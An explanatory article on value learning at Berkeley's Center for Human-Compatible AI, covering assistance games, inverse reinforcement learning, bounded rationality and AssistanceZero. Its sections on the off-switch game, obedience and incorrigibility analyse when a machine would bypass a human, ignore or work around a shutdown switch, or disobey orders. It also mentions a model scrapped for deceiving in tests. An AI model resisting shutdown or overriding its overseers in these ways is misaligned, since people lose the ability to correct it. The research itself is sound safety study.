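# Value learning and models of bounded rationality at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

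## What CHAI set out to do, and the concepts needed to follow it

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It was founded and is led by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The centre opened in August 2016, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety research, awarded it $5.6 million that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a page on an independent wiki. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) described the centre's aim as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which people can keep under control even when the machines make decisions at least as well as people do. By then the centre had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and around 30 graduate and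 postdoctoral researchers, with branches at Michigan and Cornell.

CHAI opposes what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it as though it were complete and correct. Russell finds this assumption almost everywhere in his field. His example is the software that selects posts and videos on social media. Its objective is engagement, and Russell holds that systems built to maximise it have pushed users towards political extremes, which was not part of the objective. Researchers still dispute how large that effect is, but the example doesn't depend on it, because a machine that treats engagement as the whole of what people want has no reason to look for side effects. CHAI says more generally on its *Research* page that any first attempt to write down human values formally "is bound to be wrong in important ways".

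The centre therefore proposes that the machine should not take its objective as given. The 2020 report sets out three principles: "the machine's objective is to help humans in realizing the future we prefer", "the machine is explicitly uncertain about those human preferences", and "human behavior provides evidence of human preferences". Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, repeated them word for word. This approach is a form of value learning, the general name for building machines that find out what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective, and the machine keeps learning while it works. The best-known formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

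Russell claims that machines of this kind act cautiously, defer to people, let people switch them off and, "under some conditions", are provably beneficial. Many of those conditions come from the principle that human behaviour is evidence of human preferences. An observer can infer preferences from behaviour only with some idea of how one leads to the other, and the connection is irregular because people hurry, forget, misjudge and change their minds.

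Russell was aware of this difficulty before the centre existed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on large-scale risks, backed one of his projects with a recommended $342,727. The summary in the institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* uses cancer as an example. Humanity has not cured cancer, but a machine would be wrong to conclude that humanity does not much care about it, because the failure reflects what people are able to do. Three of the project's four aims concerned a mathematical framework for value alignment, methods for achieving it, and the relation between a machine's ability, its degree of alignment and the harm a person might suffer. The fourth was to understand what "the computational limitations of humans and machines" imply for value alignment. Machines are included because they too have to stop deliberating at some point and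 act.

Both parts of that early plan remain among the five areas of greatest focus named on CHAI's research page, as "value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning" and "models of bounded or imperfect rationality". The other three are rational agency and causality, cooperation between humans and robots, and systems of many agents. The publications listed under these headings are not all the work of Russell's own group. CHAI notes that many are collaborations with other groups, and some come from the psychology laboratory of Tom Griffiths, a CHAI faculty member now at Princeton, with co-authors elsewhere.

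### A walker, a doughnut shop and a café

A woman walking down a street in the morning comes to a doughnut shop and goes in. She does not reach the café two blocks further on. A machine meant to help her tomorrow has to conclude something from this.

She may simply prefer doughnuts. She may prefer the café and have meant to go there, but given in when she smelled frying. She may not have known that the café was open, or she may have known but not thought of it. Her behavior looks the same in all four cases, but the useful help differs. If she prefers doughnuts, she would like her order ready. If she was tempted, she might be grateful for a route that avoids the shop. If she didn't know the café was open, she needs its opening hours, and if she didn't think of it, she needs a reminder. A machine that always assumes the simplest explanation, that she prefers doughnuts, will lead her to the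 counter every day even if she is trying to give them up.

Researchers describe such scenes with terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is everything about the situation that is relevant to the choice. Here, the state is that she is outside the doughnut shop at half past eight. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as going in or walking on. The *reward function* gives each state or outcome a number for how much she wants it. Suppose doughnuts are worth 4 to her, the café 7, and each block of walking −1. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it may involve chance. "Stop at the first open shop" is a policy, and so is "go in on three mornings out of ten, at random".

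Immediate reward is a poor guide for her, since the first block towards the café costs 1 and brings nothing. She needs the *long-run value* of each action, which counts the reward that comes at once and the reward still to be had afterwards. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, write it as

$$Q^*(s,a) = R^*(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

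Here $R^*$ is the true reward function, $s$ the current state, $a$ the action, and $s'$ the next state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random outcomes, and the maximum means she chooses as well as possible from then on. Going into the doughnut shop has a value of 4 and walking on has a value of −1 − 1 + 7 = 5, so she does better to walk on.

*Regret* is the difference between the value of the best available choice and the value of the choice made. If the machine infers that she likes doughnuts best and takes her to the shop, she gets 4 instead of 5, so the regret is 1 each morning it makes this mistake. Regret is calculated the same way for a person's own choices while she is still learning what is good.

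The machine also needs a way to revise its beliefs. *Bayesian updating* weights each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Let the machine begin with even odds on "she prefers doughnuts" and "she prefers the café". Suppose that people who prefer doughnuts go into the shop on 90 mornings in 100, and people who prefer the café slip and go in on 30. After one visit, the probability that she prefers doughnuts is

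$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

But the figure of 30 is an assumption about how café lovers behave, not something learnt from watching her. If they give in to temptation on 60 mornings in 100, the same visit raises the probability only to 0.6. If they go in as often as doughnut lovers do, because they don't know the café is open, the probability stays at 0.5 and the machine learns nothing from the visit.

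The *human model* is the assumed rule that turns a person's reward function and situation into behaviour, and in this small calculation it matters as much as the visit does. The usual choice is noisy rationality, which assumes that people pick better options more often, but not always. Any such rule may fail to match how the person really decides. This mismatch is called *misspecification*, and Russell described it in 2020 as "somewhat inevitable" when a machine learns goals from what people physically do.

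*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) applies this kind of inference to whole courses of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, whereas IRL looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour. For example, someone who cycles to work along the river every day, although the main road is five minutes quicker, presumably places some value on the river. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell developed it further in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended IRL both for modelling how people and animals learn and for supplying the reward function for a machine that has to behave well in a particular domain.

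Ng and Russell argued for inferring a reward function rather than just copying behaviour, because a reward function is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy is. A reward function is also easier to apply in new situations. A machine that has inferred that the cyclist likes rivers can plan her a route in a new city, which it could not do if it had only copied her turns. Engineers use IRL this way for self-driving vehicles, inferring a reward function from expert drivers and applying it on roads the experts never drove.

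The standard approach to IRL assumes that the observed person is at least approximately optimal. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, had disputed this view of human choice since the 1950s. He argued that people decide with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, a condition he called *bounded rationality*. For example, a person looking for a flat takes the first one that meets her limits on rent and travel, instead of viewing and ranking every flat in the city. Simon called this satisficing. An observer who assumes that she compared every flat would infer that she preferred this one to all the others, including those she never saw.

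The walker who did not know that the café was open and the walker who did not think of it both fit Simon's description directly. Temptation is harder to classify because it is a *systematic bias*, a departure from the best choice that recurs in the same direction, and theorists disagree over how many such biases come from limits on thinking. Random slips cancel out if the machine watches for long enough, but however many mornings it watches, a walker who keeps giving in to temptation looks the same as one who likes doughnuts.

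### The group in 2026

CHAI is still active, and its interests have widened. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by student researchers in a year, on subjects from recommender systems to a simple way of beating superhuman Go programs. The *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), a June meeting for about 250 invited people, called for posters on value alignment, assistance games and bounded rationality, as well as the safety of language models, interpretability, formal verification and AI governance. CHAI's stated ambition has changed little. Its *Our Research* page refers to "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles".

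Several people behind the early papers have moved on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the paper that introduced the assistance game, went to MIT in 2021, and Rohin Shah, who worked on learning human biases from data, went to DeepMind. Adam Gleave founded the research organisation FAR AI. CHAI's *Our People* page lists ten faculty members, including Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Griffiths from the earlier years and newer members such as Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. The page is not a reliable guide to current roles, since one entry still describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Recent work by the centre's postdoctoral researchers stays close to the principle of uncertainty. In the project listed first on CHAI's home page, Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues study how a machine can learn when to act alone and when to hand over to an expert.

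Russell has not changed his remedy. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, he blamed current chatbots' flattery on training that rewards them for pleasing the user. He argued for systems that are never entirely certain of their objective and that serve the interests of humanity as a whole rather than those of one user. In October 2026, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quoted him as saying "I think it's about time" in reaction to OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests.

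He also continues to work on the technical problem with colleagues at Berkeley. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including him, drop the assumption that the observed person already knows what is good for her. Their example is a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers most. They show that a stronger assumption about how she learns and decides lets an observer find out more about what she wants. If the observer can assume only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can do well by treating her latest choice as the best one, and its total regret will barely exceed hers. But it cannot count on recovering her reward function, because for every method of prediction there is some learner on whom the error keeps growing in proportion to time. If it can also assume noisy rationality, with her estimates of the options converging on the truth, it can recover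 the rewards from how often she picks each option, once it fixes their sum. These are theorems about idealised learners, and nobody has shown that viewers learn in either way.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies how the machine can learn to play. Earlier programs played assistance games well in tests, but without proof that they would learn to play well in general. In the paper's version of the game, the person's preference can change from round to round. The assistant never sees the preference, only her actions and the reward the two of them then earn. The paper gives one learning procedure for the person and one for the assistant. Together, these earn about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average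 per round becomes negligible as the game goes on. No efficient procedure can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

The guarantee requires that in every round the person run an algorithm that works out a joint plan for herself and the assistant from all her past preferences, and then play her part in it. People don't do this in everyday life, so the theorem does not show how well the assistant would do with a partner whose rationality is bounded.

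## How the assistance game makes a machine learn from and defer to a person

A machine could use inverse reinforcement learning to learn what people want, then act on the result. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults in this plan. The first is that a machine that watches someone head for the coffee pot every morning, and adopts her reward function as its own, ends up seeking coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by giving the machine the fixed goal of getting her what she values.

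The second fault, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the person does her task efficiently, as an expert would with nobody watching. Working efficiently is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee never shows where she keeps the spare supplies, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The assistance game, which the paper called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), deals with both faults by making the person and the machine partners.

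### The rules

The game has a set of world states $S$, and both players see the current one. The person chooses actions from a set $A^H$ and the machine from a set $A^R$. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. Both players then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where the parameter $\theta$ represents what the person wants, such as which meal she is after. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

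Before the first round, a starting state and a value of $\theta$ are drawn at random from a prior distribution. The person sees $\theta$, while the machine knows the prior but not $\theta$. In each round, the two players act and observe each other's actions. An optimal pair of policies maximizes their expected total reward. When they play well, the person teaches and the machine learns because this raises their shared total, though the rules require neither.

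Alan Fern and colleagues had studied a similar problem in 2014, in which a helper did not know its user's goal. They treated the user as part of the helper's environment, which gave her no reason to adapt her behaviour to what the helper knew. The CIRL paper therefore made her a player in the game.

Games in which two partners hold different information are among the hardest planning problems known. The assistance game is easier because the only private information is $\theta$, which only the person knows. The game can be reduced to the problem of an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see but does not know $\theta$. In each round, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". This is a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision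 process (POMDP), for which general methods exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can match any pair of policies in the original game, and that the coordinator's problem has only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$.

To play optimally, the machine therefore needs only the current state and an up-to-date probability for each value of $\theta$, not the whole history. But the coordinator's rule for the person has to cover every value of $\theta$, so the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of values. The reduction also assumes that both players follow a plan fixed in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

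### Why Harriet makes one of each

In the paper's example, a person, here called Harriet, and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $t$ to Harriet and a staple is worth $1-t$. The machine starts by treating every value of $t$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Then the machine, working alone, makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

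Suppose Harriet ignores the machine. Two clips are worth $2t$ to her, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth $2(1-t)$, so she makes two clips whenever $t$ is above 0.5 and two staples whenever it is below. After seeing two clips, the machine can infer that $t$ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Rewards here are proportional to quantities, so it should act as though $t$ were equal to that average. The expected value is 67.5 for 90 clips and 50 for 50 of each, so it makes the clips. After seeing two staples, it makes 90 staples. It practically never makes 50 of each, even though that would be best for her when $t$ is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

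Now let Harriet foresee how the machine will respond. Two clips lead to 90 more, one of each leads to 50 more of each, and two staples lead to 90 more staples. The totals are

$$92t, \qquad 51, \qquad 92(1-t)$$

She makes two clips only when $92t$ exceeds 51, which happens when $t$ is above about 0.554. She makes two staples when $t$ is below about 0.446, and one of each in between. At $t = 0.52$, making one of each is worth 1 on her own turn, instead of 1.04 for two clips, but it raises the total from 47.84 to 51. Averaged over all values of $t$, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because her choice changes for just 11 per cent of them.

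A machine that reads Harriet as acting only for herself still chooses correctly in this game. It takes her making one of each to mean that $t$ is exactly 0.5, and makes 50 of each. But it is too certain about $t$. Suppose a further order comes in for 100 clips or 100 staples, with no mixture allowed, and the machine may ask Harriet first. A machine that read her correctly can infer only that $t$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, so asking her raises the expected value from 50 to about 52.7. The machine that took her to be acting alone is certain that $t$ is 0.5, so it calculates that asking would add nothing.

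Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the example to prove more generally that acting as if alone is not always a person's best response, even when the machine expects it. They then tested this on a simulated grid with several areas of reward. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered while the machine watched, and in the second half the machine acted on what it had inferred. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the area with the most reward and stayed there, so the machine learned where that area was and little else. The "instructive" demonstrator gave up some reward to visit other valuable areas too. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the machine did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the test shows what good teaching can achieve but not whether people teach that way.

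A person who chooses her actions with the learner in mind is *pedagogic*, and a learner that allows for this when it interprets her is *pragmatic*. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) based a solution method on this pairing, borrowing its model of the person from research on human teaching. Each side's behaviour has to fit the other's, and there may be more than one way to do this. For example, a raised hand can mean "stop" or "come here", as long as both people use the same meaning. A machine that settles on one convention while its user follows another will misread her. A later section covers tests of the effects of such mistakes.

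*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) specifies what a machine misses when it ignores teaching. Suppose that someone who wants a sandwich has to start with bread, while someone who wants soup can start equally well with bread or tomatoes. The machine initially considers the two goals equally likely, then sees her take bread. If she acts as though she were alone, the probability that she wants a sandwich rises only to two thirds, even if she never makes a mistake, because half of the soup-makers would also have taken bread. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling, and it appears whenever all the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another. If soup-makers know that the machine is watching and take tomatoes, taking bread shows that she wants a sandwich, and the ceiling disappears. The paper proposes a single round of this mutual reasoning and gives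 conditions under which it is enough to recover an optimal solution of the whole game.

### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because it can't pursue the objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the machine would still have that reason if it were uncertain about its objective.

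In their game the machine is considering one action. The action has a value $U$ to the person, which she knows and the machine does not. The machine can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the machine treats every value of $U$ from −40 to +60 as equally likely. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the machine waits and the person never makes a mistake, she lets it act in the 60 per cent of cases where $U$ is positive, which are worth 30 on average, and stops it in the rest, which are worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, which is 8 more than acting at once, because she prevents the harmful actions.

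Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds for any belief about $U$. If the person makes no errors, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The person's decision matters to the machine because it provides information about $U$. A power cut caused by lightning would provide no such information, so the machine would have reason to guard against it.

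Now let her make the wrong decision at a constant rate $e$. If she were wrong every time, she would let through only the harmful actions, which contribute $0.4 \times (-20) = -8$ on average. Waiting is then worth

$$(1-e)\times 18 + e\times(-8) = 18 - 26e$$

This is more than 10 only when $e$ is below about 0.31. When $e$ is higher, a machine acting only in her interests does better by bypassing her.

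A constant error rate is unkind to most people, who are less likely to wave through a disaster than a small nuisance. The paper therefore assumes noisy rationality. The probability that she lets the action go ahead is $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. (The paper's own $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, so that zero means perfect rationality.) If the machine's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

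$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of $\pi$, or how quickly she becomes more willing as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that she overrules what the machine would have done unaided. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to the action's value, as with the lightning. The first term is the machine's gain from her interventions being related to that value, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty.

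If $\beta = 0.1$, she lets through an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth −40 about 2 per cent of the time. The machine expects a value of 10, as before. If its standard deviation is 29, roughly the spread of the earlier example, waiting gains it about 5.6. If it has narrowed its estimate to a standard deviation of 5, waiting loses it about 2.3. She is equally competent in both cases, but the machine acts without her in the second because it is more confident in its estimate.

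Sometimes this is the right result. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a bad judge of its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, in which a machine that is too uncertain about what the person wants keeps stopping to ask and is too inefficient to be useful. Making the machine as unsure as possible is therefore not a good way to make it safe. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

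In this simplified game, the machine can learn about $U$ only from whether the person presses the switch. The paper acknowledges that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

In the game, the person also knows everything relevant to the action's value, but real people often don't. Suppose that value is the sum of her taste, which only she knows and which is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +10, and a condition that only the machine can see, which is equally likely to be +15 or −15. If the machine sees +15, the action is certain to be good for her, and going ahead is worth 15 on average. If the machine waits and she judges by her taste alone, she will stop it half the time, so waiting is worth only 10 on average. The machine therefore has a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person, unless it can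 tell her what it has seen and she believes it.

### Orders and obedience

The off-switch game lasts for one decision and takes the machine's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the machine learns over many rounds. In each round the person orders an action, and the machine either carries out the order or does something else. The machine treats every order as evidence about her reward function.

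A machine that learns what a person wants never does worse in expectation than one that obeys blindly, provided it has a correct model of her and acts on the average of its beliefs. The two do equally well only if she always gives the best order, in which case the learning machine always obeys her. Otherwise, it can do better only by sometimes refusing. Its obedience therefore falls as it learns, until it follows her only when she is right. An erratic person can eventually gain more from such a machine, but the gain takes longer because her orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

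This theorem assumes a correct model, and much of the paper is about incorrect ones. The effect of a wrong rationality parameter $\beta$ depends on how the machine infers the reward function. If it uses no prior and chooses the reward function that makes her orders so far most probable, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales its estimates and doesn't change its actions. A wrong $\beta$ can change the actions of a fully Bayesian machine, because $\beta$ determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior. The machine without a prior also gives her more benefit of the doubt at the start. It will follow her first order if any machine that infers a reward function from her orders would.

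Leaving out something she might care about is more dangerous. The machines in the paper score each action by its features, such as speed or comfort, and have to learn how much each feature matters to her. If a car has no feature for travel sickness and its passenger keeps telling it to take bends more slowly, it can explain her orders only as mistakes. In the simulations, a machine that lacked relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A machine with irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one.

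Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. The machine obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are, while checking separately for each one whether it could find a reward function that makes that order the best choice. If it often can't, it probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. The test restored most of the lost value in their simulations, where the orders came from artificial people drawn from the noisy-rationality model. They recommended that machines err on the side of obedience for now.

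### When the machine has learned enough

Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition from Nate Soares and colleagues that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adopts. The standard objection to the off-switch result is that the machine is corrigible only while it is still learning. It waits for the person's answer because that answer contains information it lacks. Once it has learned all it can expect to learn from her, her answer no longer changes its beliefs, and it can dismiss her attempt to switch it off as another mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, named this the problem of fully updated deference.

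The numerical example above shows this problem, since the machine stops deferring to the same person when the standard deviation falls from 29 to 5. If the machine's beliefs are correct, this does her no harm, because it refuses her only when she is mistaken. Milli and colleagues count that as an advantage. The objection becomes serious when the beliefs are wrong, because the machine resists correction most firmly when it is confidently mistaken, which is the case an off switch is meant for.

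*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how this can happen. In the first, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead, which gives 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says and whatever it believes about $\theta$. As a result, she loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. She can never gain more than 2 in a game, so no strategy gives her a positive expected result.

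Adding an off switch does not help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. The faulty machine calculates that going ahead is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores the switch. If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives her an average result of 0.9. But if the machine has a way to avoid the switch, the faulty version takes it and she again ends up with a loss.

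Carey tried two further fixes. The first gives the machine a large reward for shutting down, which makes it shut down even when it is working properly. The second gives it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch lowers the machine's reward at all, but fails if avoiding the switch raises it even slightly.

The sign error and its probability of one in ten are stipulated, so these games don't show how often real systems would go wrong. They do show that the earlier theorems depend on the machine's beliefs being the right ones given the evidence. The faulty machine gives zero probability to its reward function having the wrong sign. A defender of CHAI's approach could reply that the machine should have allowed for this possibility, and would then have learned from the person's objections. Carey answers that such a machine would have to be uncertain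 about everything that could matter, and that nobody can do Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values. Designers will rely on approximations, and a safeguard against their errors has to work when the approximations are bad. A check like the one in the obedience paper catches some kinds of error but leaves the machine incorrigible with respect to the others.

CHAI has largely conceded the point. Russell's 2020 report calls the off-switch game "a partial solution to corrigibility". It says that a machine with a misspecified prior may wrongly conclude that it knows human preferences perfectly, and that such a machine "can still resist shutdown". The report claims only that the paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem and made its assumptions easier to discuss. It also concludes from the obedience paper that, since the best-performing machines sometimes disobey, economic pressure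 for efficiency will tend to produce machines that ignore some of their users' instructions. ARCHES, which the report lists among CHAI's work, also accepts Carey's conclusion.

The remaining disagreement is about engineering. CHAI expects a suitably broad prior to keep the machine uncertain where it needs to be. Carey would rather rely on one small module that somebody has checked, even if the rest of the system is faulty. However, he found no satisfactory way to stop the machine from working around that module.

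### From two recipes to 10^400 houses

For years the theory relied on tiny examples, because nobody could solve larger games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed one obstacle to solving them. In its example, a person and a machine prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. In each round, each can add one ingredient or nothing, so each has four actions. Only the person knows which recipe they are making.

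The coordinator described earlier has to consider every rule that assigns one of her four actions to each possible recipe. With two recipes there are 16 such rules, which make 64 combinations with the machine's four actions. With ten recipes there are more than four million combinations.

Most of this search is unnecessary. When a planning program evaluates a plan for the machine, the plan already specifies how the machine will respond to each of her possible actions. She knows the recipe, so the program can calculate the long-run value of each of her actions and assume that she takes the best one. It then has to search over only the machine's four actions, however many recipes there are. Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut, a modified form of the standard step for updating values in planning, still finds the optimal policy. With exact methods, it was several orders of magnitude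 faster.

The shortcut also works for people who don't always take the best action. It requires only that the probability of each action depend on its long-run value, as it does in noisy rationality and various models from cognitive science. A person who misjudges those values is harder to model this way, because the calculation uses the true values, which account for everything the machine will do later. The walker who doesn't know that the café is open is acting on different values, so a designer would have to model her ignorance separately.

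Even the improved method works through its options explicitly, which is infeasible for a task with very many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from a Berkeley group that includes Russell and Dragan, uses neural networks. In its task, set in a version of the building game Minecraft, an assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players one point, and each incorrect one loses them one.

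The group first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. Early in training most of the assistant's placements were wrong, and it learned to build next to nothing. The best variant, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and gave it an extra push towards correct blocks, built 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can act in her place.

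AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations before each move. AlphaZero needs the rules and the score, but an assistant is not told what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both from the history of the game. In a separate step, it uses those predictions to simulate continuations and pick a promising action. With a simulated builder, it completed 27 per cent of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

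The group compared eight versions of the simulated builder, or human model. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player as assistant in half of them. They then measured how well each model predicted those people's actions and how fast it built on its own. The table gives results for four of the models, with prediction error measured on people building alone.

| Human model | How it chooses | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House completed after 10 minutes |
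|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Noisily maximises reward | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | Maximises reward with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | Copies the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | Searches for reward but stays close to the imitation model | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The two models that only maximise reward built far too fast and predicted people badly. They also produced the worst assistants, which Laidlaw and colleagues take as a warning against modelling people as rational or even noisily rational. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it performed much worse than real builders. The combined model, piKL, came close to people on both measures, and the group used it to train their final assistant.

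They then tested that assistant on 16 participants. Each built a house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a rival assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

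This is good evidence that assistance games no longer have to be limited to toy problems. It is weaker evidence about people whose wants are hard to infer. Every participant could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so her goal was exact, and temptation and changes of mind played little part. The rival assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human helper, and the group did not test the full training method used for chatbots, which they considered hard to apply to the task. The participants also had no off switch.

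AssistanceZero also simplifies the original game by learning the best response to one fixed human model, which does not adjust its behaviour to teach the assistant. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, described in the previous section, come closer to the two-sided game, and they work when the assistant uses any learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way. Messages would replace blocks, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, and a third, prompted to behave like a user, would be the human model.

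## How a reward function is inferred from noisy choices

An assistant in an assistance game has to infer probabilities for what a person wants from what it sees her do. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, divide this problem between a forward model, which predicts a person's actions from her beliefs and goals, and an inverse model, which infers her beliefs and goals from her actions. Bayesian updating derives the inverse model from the forward model, so nearly all the assumptions about people are in the forward model, which is the human model described in the previous sections.

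Write $P(\theta)$ for the machine's prior probability that her reward function is $\theta$, and $P(a \mid s, \theta)$ for the probability, under the human model, that she would then take action $a$ in state $s$. After the machine has watched her take actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, its posterior is

$$P(\theta \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

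Multiplying the probabilities of her actions assumes that the actions are independent of one another given $\theta$ and the situation, so each one counts as new evidence.

For the human model, most researchers use noisy rationality:

$$P(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action under $\theta$, and the sum is over all the actions available to her. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1. Only differences in value matter, because adding the same amount to every action's value cancels out.

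### Three visits to the doughnut shop

Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about the walker. Either the doughnut shop is worth 1 more to her than the café, after allowing for the walk, or it is worth 1 less. The machine then observes her going into the doughnut shop on three mornings.

With $\beta = 1$, a walker who prefers doughnuts goes in with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and a walker who prefers the café goes in with probability of about 0.27. Each visit multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by the ratio of these probabilities, which is $e$, or about 2.7. Three visits multiply the odds by $e^3$, or about 20, and the posterior probability that the walker prefers doughnuts is about $20/21$, or 95 per cent.

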